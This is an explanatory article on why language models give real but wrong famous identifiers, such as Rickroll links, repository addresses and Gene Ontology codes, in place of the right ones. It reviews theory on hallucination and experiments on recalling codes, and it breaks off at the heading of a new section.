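# Language models that give a famous identifier in place of the right one

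## What the error is and how it differs from making things up

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give the wrong string when asked for an exact one, such as a web address or a database code. The string they give is real, well known and works, but it belongs to something else. People usually call this error "hallucination", the general word for confident false output, which also covers strings that a model has made up. The two errors look alike, but a test that catches one can miss the other.

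The best-known case is a customer-service exchange from August 2024. Lindy, a company that sells AI assistants, uses one to answer its own customers. When a customer asked for video tutorials, the assistant sent a link to what it described as a "comprehensive video tutorial", according to PC Gamer's *I can't decide whether I want this AI customer service chatbot Rickrolling*. Lindy had no video tutorial, and the link opened the music video for Rick Astley's 1987 song "Never Gonna Give You Up". Internet users have tricked one another into opening that video through disguised links since 2007, a prank called rickrolling.

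Flo Crivello, Lindy's founder, posted a screen recording of the exchange and later offered TechCrunch a theory, which Futurism's *Literally f\*cking Rickrolling our customers* repeats. A model predicts the most likely next stretch of text. Once the assistant has written that it will send a video, a YouTube address is most likely to come next, and Crivello implied that the most likely address is the Rickroll video's. He knew of one other occurrence. His fix was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to the effect of "don't Rickroll people". That line blocks one video, but it doesn't give the assistant a tutorial to send or tell it to admit that none exists, so the next customer with the same question could still get some other wrong link.

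Two cases are only anecdotal evidence, and PC Gamer's writer wondered, half in jest, whether the whole thing was a publicity stunt. But other people have been given the same video. *LLMs and rickrolls* (2024), a personal blog post, reports that two freely downloadable models supplied the link without being asked for it. *I asked an AI for a cat video. It rickrolled me* (2025), published by the AI training platform Outlier, recounts how an Outlier employee asked an unreleased model to add a cat video to a newsletter and got Astley's video instead. When the employee asked about it, the model called the link a "playful nod to internet culture". This is weak evidence that the model was joking, because a model asked to explain its earlier output writes a plausible explanation, and a joke is by far the most plausible explanation for a Rickroll.

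### Identifiers, registries and canonical examples

The address in the Lindy case contains an identifier, a string that refers to exactly one thing in some system. Video codes, disease codes, software package names and DOIs (the permanent codes that publishers give to journal articles) are all identifiers. Each kind has a registry, a public list that determines which identifiers exist. The registry is PyPI for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages and YouTube's catalogue for public videos.

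Anyone can guess some identifiers from the name of the thing, such as numpy for the NumPy library's Python package. No one can guess an opaque identifier this way, so a person or a model has to remember it or look it up. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose opaque database codes to test how well models recall them. In the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, kidney development is GO:0001822 and kidney morphogenesis is GO:0060993, so knowing the first code doesn't help in finding the second. Addresses on GitHub, where programmers share code, are partly guessable. Someone who has heard of the list awesome-python can supply the second half of its address, vinta/awesome-python, but has to remember the owner's name.

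YouTube codes are about as opaque as an identifier can be. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, explain that YouTube gives each video a random number between zero and 18.4 quintillion, or 2<sup>64</sup>. Their team drew a random sample of videos by guessing numbers and checking them, and needed more than a billion guesses to find each video. On their later estimate of 19.4 billion public videos, about one code in 950 million leads to a public video. Neighbouring codes are unrelated, so a code that is almost right is no more likely to work than a random one. A model that writes a working YouTube link has therefore almost certainly reproduced it from its training text or copied it from text in its context.

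Some identifiers appear so often in public text that models reproduce them easily. These are canonical examples, and the code of the Astley video may well be the most famous. In November 2024, *LLMs and rickrolls* reported more than 91,000 appearances of the code on GitHub alone.

### How a model produces an identifier

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm goes through a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that did come next more probable. The model produces the eleven characters of a YouTube code the same way it produces the sentence around them, and unless it has a search tool,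 it does not consult YouTube.

Temperature is a setting that controls the draw. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software picks that token with probability

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero, where the formula no longer applies, the software simply takes the top token every time. A low temperature therefore makes a model more consistent without making it any better informed. If the famous code leads the ranking at each step, a temperature of zero returns the famous code on every run. Consistency can also be a good sign: Bombieri and colleagues found that the more popular a concept was on the web, the more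 stable and accurate the models' answers about it were as the temperature changed.

In an OpenAI forum thread about an early model, *Why doesn't text-davinci-003 return valid YouTube or TikTok video hyperlinks?*, one user made Crivello's point with the same song. The user replied that the model might well return the address of the Astley video but would make up an address for a video that was not extremely popular.

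### The possible responses

A model's responses can be sorted using an existence check, which tests whether an identifier resolves to anything, and an identity check, which tests whether it resolves to what the user wanted. The table applies both to a request for the Gene Ontology code for kidney morphogenesis.

| Response | Example | Existence check | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | GO:0060993 | Passes | Passes |
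| Substitution: a real identifier that belongs to something else | GO:0001822, which is kidney development | Passes | Fails |
| Invention: a well-formed identifier that does not exist | "GO:" and seven digits that stand for no concept | Fails | Fails |
| Placeholder: a stand-in | GO:XXXXXXX | Usually fails | Fails |
| Abstention | "I do not know the code" | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
| Looking it up | A search of the ontology, then the code it returns | Passes if the source is sound | Depends on which result the model picks |

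A substitution is canonical when the wrong identifier is a famous one. The Lindy link is one example, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a security study by Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), measured another. The researchers asked six models for the command that copies a given GitHub repository to the user's computer. For one recent project, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the address ohmyzsh/ohmyzsh in 98 of 100 runs. That address belongs to an older, very popular tool whose name, like the project's, begins with "oh my".

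Other substitutions involve less famous identifiers. *LLMs and rickrolls* reports that GPT-4o, when asked for a montage of oddly satisfying clips, gave a working link to a TED talk about body language. Whether that link counts as canonical is a matter of degree, and it is hard for outsiders to settle because they would have to count how often the link appears in the training text, which OpenAI does not publish. The smaller models in the same informal test mostly made up gibberish links when asked for other videos.

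Placeholders can be hard to grade. A stand-in such as "username" or "example.com" is harmless if the reader can see that it is one, but it is an error if the model presents it as real. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the two freely downloadable models in the blogger's test, used the Astley link as a placeholder in a sample command for downloading a video, where any user would expect to paste in their own link. In April 2026 litchralree, a user of the forum site Lemmy, reposted a complaint by the technology writer Mike Masnick about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It had built him a dummy web page with two links labeled as particular videos, and both were Rickrolls. Masnick knew that the page was a dummy, but on a strict reading the labels make these links substitutions, whereas the same link in the download command was only filler.

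A model can abstain by saying that it does not know the identifier or that the thing itself does not exist. The second was the right answer to Lindy's customer, but models often fail to give it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of errors in generated code, included a prompt asking for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models described the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a set of configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, and a reader who believes that has little reason to check the registry. In these cases the user had supplied the false name, and the models' error was failing to reject it.

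A model with a search tool can also look the identifier up. Spira and colleagues observed Cursor CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, copying recently created repositories. It chose the right repository in 93.4% of the 939 runs where it searched the web first, and in 4 of the 442 runs where it did not. Some of the errors after a search arose because several projects shared a name, so the agent still had to pick one from the results.

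### Why an existence check is not enough

The Astley link passes an existence check because the page loads and the video plays. An invented YouTube link almost certainly fails, since the odds against it matching a real video by chance are about 950 million to one. If Lindy had screened its assistant's messages for dead links, it would have blocked an invented tutorial link but not the Rickroll.

How much this matters depends on the mix of errors, and for database codes, nearly all the errors can be real codes that belong to something else. Bombieri and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 for the code of every concept in the Gene Ontology. It was right 12.7% of the time. Of its wrong answers, only 7.6% were codes that do not exist, and the rest belonged to other concepts. If a user discarded every code that does not exist, about 7 of every 100 answers would be removed, and the share of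 correct answers would rise only from 12.7% to 13.6%.

GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes from the ontology 92% of the time. The ontology has 42,854 concepts, so a random seven-digit number would match one only about 0.4% of the time. The model had evidently retained real codes, or at least the ranges in which they lie, but not which code goes with which concept. Invented codes were more common for ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, where they made up 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers.

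Substitutions are also harder for a person to notice. Few people would recognize the code for kidney development in a column of similar codes, though almost everyone recognizes the Astley video within seconds. Someone who copies a real but unintended repository gets the wrong software, with no error message. Inventions carry a different risk in open registries, where anyone can register an unclaimed name. In a practice called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models are known to invent, and the name then passes the existence check it used to fail. An identity check catches both errors, but it takes more work than an existence check, which needs only a single query. Someone has to establish what the user wanted and compare it with what the identifier leads to.

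That difference in effort is probably one reason many studies count only inventions, so researchers have measured substitution less often. Research on generated code is the main example. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) and *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) both focus on package hallucination, in which a model refers to a software package that does not exist in the registry. The first puts the error rate for packages in the Rust programming language at around 20%. Any study that checks only whether a name is in the registry will count a real but wrong package as correct.

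An error rate can also combine substitution with invention. The headline rate in Spira and colleagues, 92.4% for recent repositories, covers every answer with the wrong owner, whether or not the address leads to a real repository. Bombieri and colleagues counted the two errors separately, but a count of real but wrong identifiers does not show how many of them were famous. Finding that out requires measuring how common each wrong identifier is in public text, which they estimated by counting the web pages on which a code appears together with its name.

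## Theory: why a model that lacks the answer gives a frequent one

A model can correctly give an opaque identifier such as GO:0060993 only if it has retained the pairing of name and code, which depends largely on how often the two appeared together in its training text. The usual explanation for wrong identifiers starts from this and adds that a model without the pairing still assigns a probability to every possible string, and that strings common in public text get more of it than rare ones. Both added claims have good evidence behind them, but nearly all of it comes from questions about people, places and dates, so applying it to identifiers takes some care.

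### A floor under the error rate

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the probability that a calibrated model generates a falsehood about arbitrary facts is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could work out from the rest of the training text. Calibration means that stated probabilities match real frequencies, as when rain falls on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance.

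The number of facts that appear only once in the training text matters because it helps estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the beetles in a collector's jar belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others never appear at all. A model could in principle memorize the facts that appear once, but it can only guess or abstain on those that never appear.

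Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, placed this result in a wider argument that false statements arise as errors of classification: a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate some false ones. The version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extends the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It assumes that each question *c* has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. The training data consist of *N* examples without errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Then, with probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model whose error rate satisfies

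err ≥ sr − 2/min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the answers that the model rates above a fixed threshold.

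For a seven-digit code there are about ten million wrong answers, so the second term is negligible. The third term depends on the number of training examples. Suppose a fifth of the examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 million examples the third term is about 0.015, and the model must err at least 18.5% of the time. With one million it is 0.12, and the minimum error rate is about 8%. With 10,000 it is about 0.9, which is more than the share of singletons, so the bound gives no minimum. Kalai and Vempala's original relationship has also held up in controlled simulations. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the error rate in some cases and made the model less calibrated. This is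 consistent with the δ term, which allows a less calibrated model to have a lower error rate.

YouTube's codes fit the random-answer assumption almost perfectly, because YouTube draws them at random. The calibration assumption is more doubtful. Models are calibrated when fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, but developers then train them further to be helpful and to abstain. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would be badly calibrated. The bound therefore explains why pretraining produces a model that guesses, but not why the guessing survives later training. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that score only accuracy and so reward guessing over abstaining.

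They also concede that false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though publications are mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, and so should have a low singleton rate. This does not contradict a lower bound, since a model can always do worse. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same must hold for many repository addresses and DOIs, so a model may fail to produce a string that appeared a dozen times in its training data.

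The larger gap is that the theorem does not explain which wrong answer appears. Under its assumptions, every candidate is equally likely to be right, so a calibrated model that had not seen the answer would spread its guesses evenly over millions of codes and would rarely repeat one. In the Rickroll cases, however, requests for a tutorial and for a cat video both led to the same link.

### How a weak preference becomes a default

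In real text, some video codes follow a phrase such as "here is the video" much more often than others, and a model that has retained nothing about the particular video can still use that general pattern. Pranksters also attach the Astley link to text that promises something else, so a model that continues "comprehensive video tutorial" with the Astley code may be predicting internet text quite accurately. This additional explanation makes the Rickroll a poor test case for the general theory. No comparable prank explains why Claude Opus 4.5 gave the address ohmyzsh/ohmyzsh for a different project.

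A small lead in probability is enough to make one string dominate. Suppose a model gives one famous string a probability of 0.02 and 9,800 others 0.0001 each, and the software picks a whole string in a single draw. The temperature formula amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

| Temperature | Famous string | The 9,800 others together |
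|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios between probabilities. The famous string starts out 200 times as likely as any single rival, so it becomes 40,000 times as likely, which makes it more likely than all 9,800 rivals combined.

Real models choose token by token, which can change the outcome. Suppose that the 9,800 rare strings share just ten opening tokens, with 980 strings behind each. Each of those openings has a probability of 0.098, against 0.02 for the opening of the famous string, so at a temperature of zero the software picks one of the ten. If the rare strings have 980 different openings instead, each has a probability of only 0.001, and the software picks the famous string. A famous string therefore becomes the default only if its next token is the most probable one at the point where the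 candidates diverge. After that point, each piece of a well-memorized string makes the next piece nearly certain.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters and found this locking-in with ordinary names. In the largest models, after two tokens such as "George Washington", the next token was nearly certain even when it led to the wrong man, the agricultural scientist George Washington Carver.

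Yeom and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, sharpens a model's preferences much as lowering the temperature does. They looked at errors in which the model gave the right answer at least 20% of the probability but ranked a wrong first token highest. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest, and in Llama models from 0.33 to 0.49. In models without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.3 at every size. A string with a 2% share of the probability after pretraining could thus have a larger share in the chatbot, even if the temperature is unchanged.

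Other work also finds that models settle on one answer when many would be acceptable. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models asked to answer at random in stated proportions often favoured the most likely option, to a degree that varied by model. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), requests for a random popular butterfly produced the monarch however they were worded. Models also often chose 42 when asked to pick a number, but its share fell to 13% once the request mentioned something like a raffle ticket. Default answers that persisted across rewordings were much more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer. This suggests that rewording a request is an easy way to check where a preference for an identifier comes from. If the Astley link keeps appearing, the preference probably dates from pretraining.

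### How frequent knowledge displaces the right answer

The worked example assumes a model with no information about the right string. Models often have some, and several groups have studied how a more common association overrides it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, consider pairs of facts that share most of their wording. One of their examples is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", to which a model replied "Kim Jong Un". The phrase "North Korea" goes with the politician so strongly that the word "singer" lost its effect. They define a relative hallucination rate *R*: the probability of giving the popular answer to the rare question, divided by the probability of giving it to the popular question, where it is correct. Their law is

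*R* = α log(*P*/*P<sub>c</sub>*),

where *P* is how many times more often the popular fact appears in training than the rare one, and α and *P<sub>c</sub>* are constants fitted to the data. Laws of the same form hold for model size and for relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare question apart. In the Korean example "singer" is one token of seven, so the relative length is 7. Because of the logarithm, going from a popularity ratio of 2 to 10 raises *R* as much as going from 10 to 50.

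They fitted the law by training models from scratch on artificial sequences, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The law then predicted the error rates of existing models that they had trained further on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%. It also matches some individual errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", the model gave Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The ohmyzsh error, which confuses two projects that share the words "oh my", looks similar.

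The law is only limited evidence about identifiers, though. A logarithm grows without limit, but *R* can hardly rise much above 1, so the law must fail at some point. The Astley code appears 91,000 times on GitHub, so its ratio to a code that appears once is some 900 times larger than any ratio in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity in the training data of commercial models, or measure it precisely in any natural text.

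*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that frequency itself causes models to favour one person over another. The researchers further trained three existing models on 50 pairs of invented people who shared certain facts, varying how often a shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other. As the imbalance grew, all three models shifted towards the person they had seen with that fact more often. The size of the shift differed about tenfold, from 0.054 on the researchers' preference scale for Llama-3.2 to 0.531 for Ministral-3, so a count of appearances alone would not predict how strongly a given model responds.

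The same research group had earlier built TrapQA, a test of whether models follow a strong association against the evidence in the question. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, begin with a theorem about two competing answers, a correct one and a shortcut. The odds of the shortcut are at least roughly

[π(shortcut)/π(correct)] × [confidence of shortcut/confidence of correct],

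where π is how often each association occurred in pretraining and confidence is how surely each association, once active, leads to its answer. The theorem assumes that the question itself does not shift the balance between the two, and with that assumption frequency wins almost by construction. Hu and colleagues adopt it to keep the mathematics manageable and do not propose that context never matters. As it happens, the assumption suits opaque identifiers better than it suits their own examples. If a model has not retained the pair, the title of a video gives it no evidence about the code.

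Their main test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions. Each describes two similar scientists in terms that fit both, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist is meant. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, although Gemini had helped write the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%. The researchers also asked two simpler questions about the decisive facts. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both correctly but failed to apply the facts.

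Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured famous names. GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting, for instance, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as a person with an award, and not from fame in general. Famous candidates are likely easier to rule out because models have more information about them.

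Something similar could in principle keep models from wrongly giving famous identifiers. The unreleased model that Outlier's employee tested could evidently recognize the Astley link once it appeared in the text. If models recognize famous codes that reliably, they make these substitutions partly because they fail to use knowledge they have, and they might catch the error by checking the link before sending it.

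### Whether the right answer was available

A model that gives a wrong identifier may still have the right one stored, as is often the case when models get general knowledge wrong. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to recall, and attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. Frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to a model's internals. If the model gives the right answer to an equivalent rewording of the question, it had stored that answer.

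Results from Yeom and colleagues point the same way. In 16–47% of the errors of instruction-tuned models, the right answer had at least 20% of the probability when the model began to answer, though they could measure this only for the first token. The share grew with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a token that fits the right answer but continued with a wrong one, as with "Adam Levine" in place of "Adam Smith". Some probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model gave weight to "Adam Smith". The remaining cases, where the first token was also wrong, make up only 2.9–10.2% of all errors.

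One of their explanations for the strict cases hardly applies to identifiers, because an identifier usually has only one correct spelling. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, the right answer had about half the probability, but that was split among "Saint", "St" and another opening, so a wrong answer beginning with "Mos" won with 31%. Yeom and colleagues found a different pattern in large instruction-tuned models, which can also occur with identifiers. The right answer's probability was already concentrated on a single form, but a wrong answer had a higher probability.

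If a strong wrong string only hides the right one, removing its advantage should bring the right one back. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this. In 67–82% of failures, the models' baseline preference, averaged over many contexts, already favoured the wrong answer they gave, and this baseline tracked how common the tokens are. But removing the component linked to frequency from Llama-3.1-8B's internal state recovered only 2.5% of the right answers, compared with 0.8% for a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, the removal did no better than chance. Frequency seems to affect which wrong answer a model gives more than it causes the model to miss the right one. For identifiers, where the right string is often missing altogether, this is a further reason to expect little from a rule such as Lindy's ban on Rickrolls.

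### Fallback behaviours

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. They asked for more facts than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, and for facts about invented people. They found three fallbacks, which appear in a fixed order as models get stronger. The weakest models repeat themselves. Somewhat stronger ones produce degenerate text, such as a list of web addresses that differ only in their last letters. The strongest give new, plausible but false answers. More parameters, longer pretraining and instruction tuning all shifted models towards false answers. Within a single list the order was reversed, with correct items first, then false ones, then repetitions.

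When the subject was fictitious, the share of false answers from the openly available Pythia models rose from about 15% below one billion parameters to over 30% in larger models, and none of the models abstained. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but increased false answers and lost some correct ones. In the worked example, a higher temperature would therefore break up the default, but it would probably just replace one repeated wrong string with many different ones.

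Ivgi and colleagues looked for models falling back on verbatim passages of their training text and found none. Reciting a memorized code would be a small case of this, so their finding is some evidence against the idea that uncertainty alone causes recitation. But they asked for short facts, for which a model can always compose something plausible, whereas a YouTube link requires eleven characters that follow no pattern, and a memorized code is one of the few continuations more probable than the rest. They also counted real but wrong answers together with invented ones, so their data cannot show which of the two becomes more common as models get larger.

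### Internal signals for known and unknown things

A model that lacks an identifier could abstain, but it often answers anyway, and research on models' internals offers a partial explanation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that one model had a default tendency to refuse, which internal signals for familiar entities switch off. When those signals fire by mistake, the model answers without the necessary knowledge.

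Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal numbers into a long list of signals. Most of these are zero at any moment, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, one signal responded almost only to known entities and another almost only to unknown ones. When the researchers amplified the unknown-entity signal, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly every question, even about a famous player. When they amplified the known-entity signal, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

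*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) later confirmed the effect in a repeat of the experiment, where abstentions rose from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions. But Ferrando and colleagues estimate that the amplification is about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. An experiment with such strong amplification shows that the signal can cause a refusal, but not that it normally decides whether the model answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) locates components inside the model that contribute to the choice between answering and abstaining. In experiments on a Polish model, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that the same kind of intervention can suppress abstention as easily as produce it.

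These signals respond to the thing an identifier refers to, not to the identifier itself. GPT-4 can explain kidney development at length without having retained its Gene Ontology number. If familiarity with a name switches off the tendency to refuse, the model will be least inclined to abstain when the thing is well known but its identifier is not, as is the case for a large share of database codes, DOIs and repository addresses. This remains a conjecture, since Ferrando and colleagues tested facts about entities such as players and films, not identifiers.

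Strong associations also make models less likely to refuse. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented people and varied how strongly surnames predicted facts about them, such as birthplace. They also taught the models to reply "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people. The models gave that reply less often when surnames predicted the facts more reliably, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. A repository name that resembles a famous project's may well have the same effect.

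### Which wrong string appears

Together these accounts predict that errors will occur, and roughly when. On which string will appear, they differ.

| Account | When it predicts an error | Wrong string it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on arbitrary facts | Training text states many facts once or never | None in particular |
| Sharpened preference | One string leads at the point where candidates diverge | The most common string in that context |
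| Knowledge overshadowing | A popular thing shares most of the request's wording | The identifier of the popular thing |
| Shortcut associations | One detail of the request points strongly elsewhere | The identifier tied to that detail, famous or not |
| Known-entity signals | The name is familiar and the identifier is not | None; only an answer where the model should abstain |

The recorded cases fit frequency in context better than frequency overall. If models always gave the most common repository address, unrelated requests would all produce the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 instead gave an address that shares its opening words with the project in the request, which fits overshadowing or a shortcut association. The Lindy link has no such connection with the request, so the explanation there has to be either the code's general popularity or the prank itself. An account that can use general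 popularity to explain one case and similar wording to explain another is hard to refute. To be testable, it would have to predict the wrong string before anyone asks the model.

The theory is less successful at separating substitution from invention, because the bound counts both as errors. Overshadowing and shortcut associations, as originally described, produce only real answers to other questions, so they cannot explain a code that does not exist. An invention probably arises when the model joins a piece of one memorized string to a piece of another, or to characters that merely look right. Whether the resulting code exists depends on the registry as much as on the model. Where real codes lie close together, as in parts of the Gene Ontology, a one-digit error can produce another real code, which is a substitution even if that code is not famous. On YouTube, a one-character error almost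 always produces an identifier that does not exist. Such differences between registries may partly explain why GPT-4's wrong answers included more invented codes for diseases than for genes.

Consistency across runs could plausibly distinguish canonical substitutions from inventions when the identifiers are opaque codes, but it is not a reliable test for package names. Wang and colleagues put factual questions to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 ten times each. The more often the things in the question and in the model's answer appeared together on Wikipedia, the more often the model repeated that answer and the more confidence it reported, even when it was wrong. Canonical substitutions should therefore vary less from run to run than inventions do. This cannot hold for package names in general, because slopsquatting works only if models invent the same name repeatedly. Package names consist of ordinary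 words, so a model can produce the same unregistered name every time by combining common words in the most predictable way.

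## Recall experiments with database and medical codes

Database codes offer the most direct test of these accounts, because they are opaque and the full list of valid ones is public. In most experiments, however, researchers ask the model for the code and nothing else, which discourages it from abstaining. The error rates below therefore mostly describe forced guesses, and a model might abstain more often in ordinary use.

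### Four models and four catalogues

Bombieri and colleagues, whose Gene Ontology results for GPT-4 were discussed earlier, tested four models on four catalogues. Each prompt gave the name of one concept and asked for its code, at a temperature of zero and without examples or a search tool. They used every concept in the Gene Ontology and all 15,543 native terms in Uberon, an anatomy catalogue covering many species. They also used the 11,494 less specific disease codes from ICD-10 and 30,000 entries, ranging from popular to obscure, from Wikidata, a general database of about 100 million entries. Only an exact match counted as correct.

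| Model | Gene Ontology | Uberon | ICD-10 | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.7% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.4% | 0.03% | 6.5% | 0.01% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1% | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 37.5% | 0.7% |

The scores for Wikidata were low even though it covers many famous people and places. People rarely write the Wikidata code next to the name, whereas doctors and biologists often do so with ICD-10 and Gene Ontology codes. Bombieri and colleagues counted the web pages on which Google found a concept's name together with its code, and sorted the concepts into 50 groups by that count. For the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between a group's web count and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree completely. GPT-4 made no errors in some of the groups with the highest counts.

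Pythia's score of zero on Uberon is even simpler to explain, because 15,494 of the 15,543 Uberon codes do not appear in PubMed, the biomedical archive that was one source of its training data.

Like GPT-4's, the other models' wrong answers for the Gene Ontology were mostly real codes. Only about 6% to 12% of each model's errors were nonexistent codes. The models also repeatedly gave the same codes for different concepts.

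| Model | Share of wrong answers that do not exist | Distinct codes given for 42,854 concepts | Average uses of each code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 6.9% | 1,353 | about 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8% | 5,558 | about 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4% | 7,182 | about 6 |
| GPT-4 | 7.6% | 12,308 | about 3.5 |

Pythia gave just 30 different codes for more than 15,000 Uberon terms, the extreme case of substitution. But the proportion of real codes among the errors depends heavily on the catalogue. For ICD-10, between 30% and 54% of the errors were codes that do not exist.

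The codes that GPT-4 substituted often belonged to concepts with similar names. Bombieri and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of words two names share by the total number of distinct words in the two names. "Kidney development" and "kidney morphogenesis" share one of three distinct words, so they score 0.33. The average score between the right concept and the one whose code the model gave was 0.34 for GPT-4, 0.30 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for Gemini and 0.15 for Pythia. Some overlap would occur by chance, because Gene Ontology names are formulaic and many begin with "regulation of", but the stronger models' wrong answers had names clearly closer to that of the right concept.

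### Whether the repeated codes are popular

A model that keeps giving the same codes could be repeating famous ones or arbitrary ones. To find out which, Bombieri and colleagues took the 500 codes that each model repeated most and looked at which of the 50 popularity groups they came from. A simple count would mislead, because the groups differ greatly in size: far more concepts are rare on the web than common. They therefore calculated an over-representation ratio for each group *B*,

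*R<sub>B</sub>* = *n<sub>B</sub>* / (*k* × *N<sub>B</sub>*/*N*),

where *k* is 500, *n<sub>B</sub>* is how many of the 500 fall in the group, *N<sub>B</sub>* is the group's size and *N* is the number of codes in all groups. The bottom half of the fraction is the number we would expect if popularity made no difference.

Suppose a catalogue has 40,000 codes and its most popular group contains 400 of them, or 1%. We would expect 5 of the 500 most repeated codes to come from that group by chance. If 60 do, the ratio of observed to expected codes is 12, so popular codes are heavily over-represented. If the least popular group contains 10,000 codes, or 25%, we would expect 125 of the 500 to come from it. If only 25 do, the ratio is 0.2.

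For the Gene Ontology, the ratio rose steeply with popularity in three of the four models, with correlations of 0.87 for Pythia, 0.87 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.95 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 showed no correlation, and its most repeated codes were spread fairly evenly over the groups. For ICD-10, Pythia and Gemini again favoured popular codes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not.

This is the best available evidence that canonical substitution happens with opaque codes as well as video links, though one model does not show the pattern.

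### Stable answers

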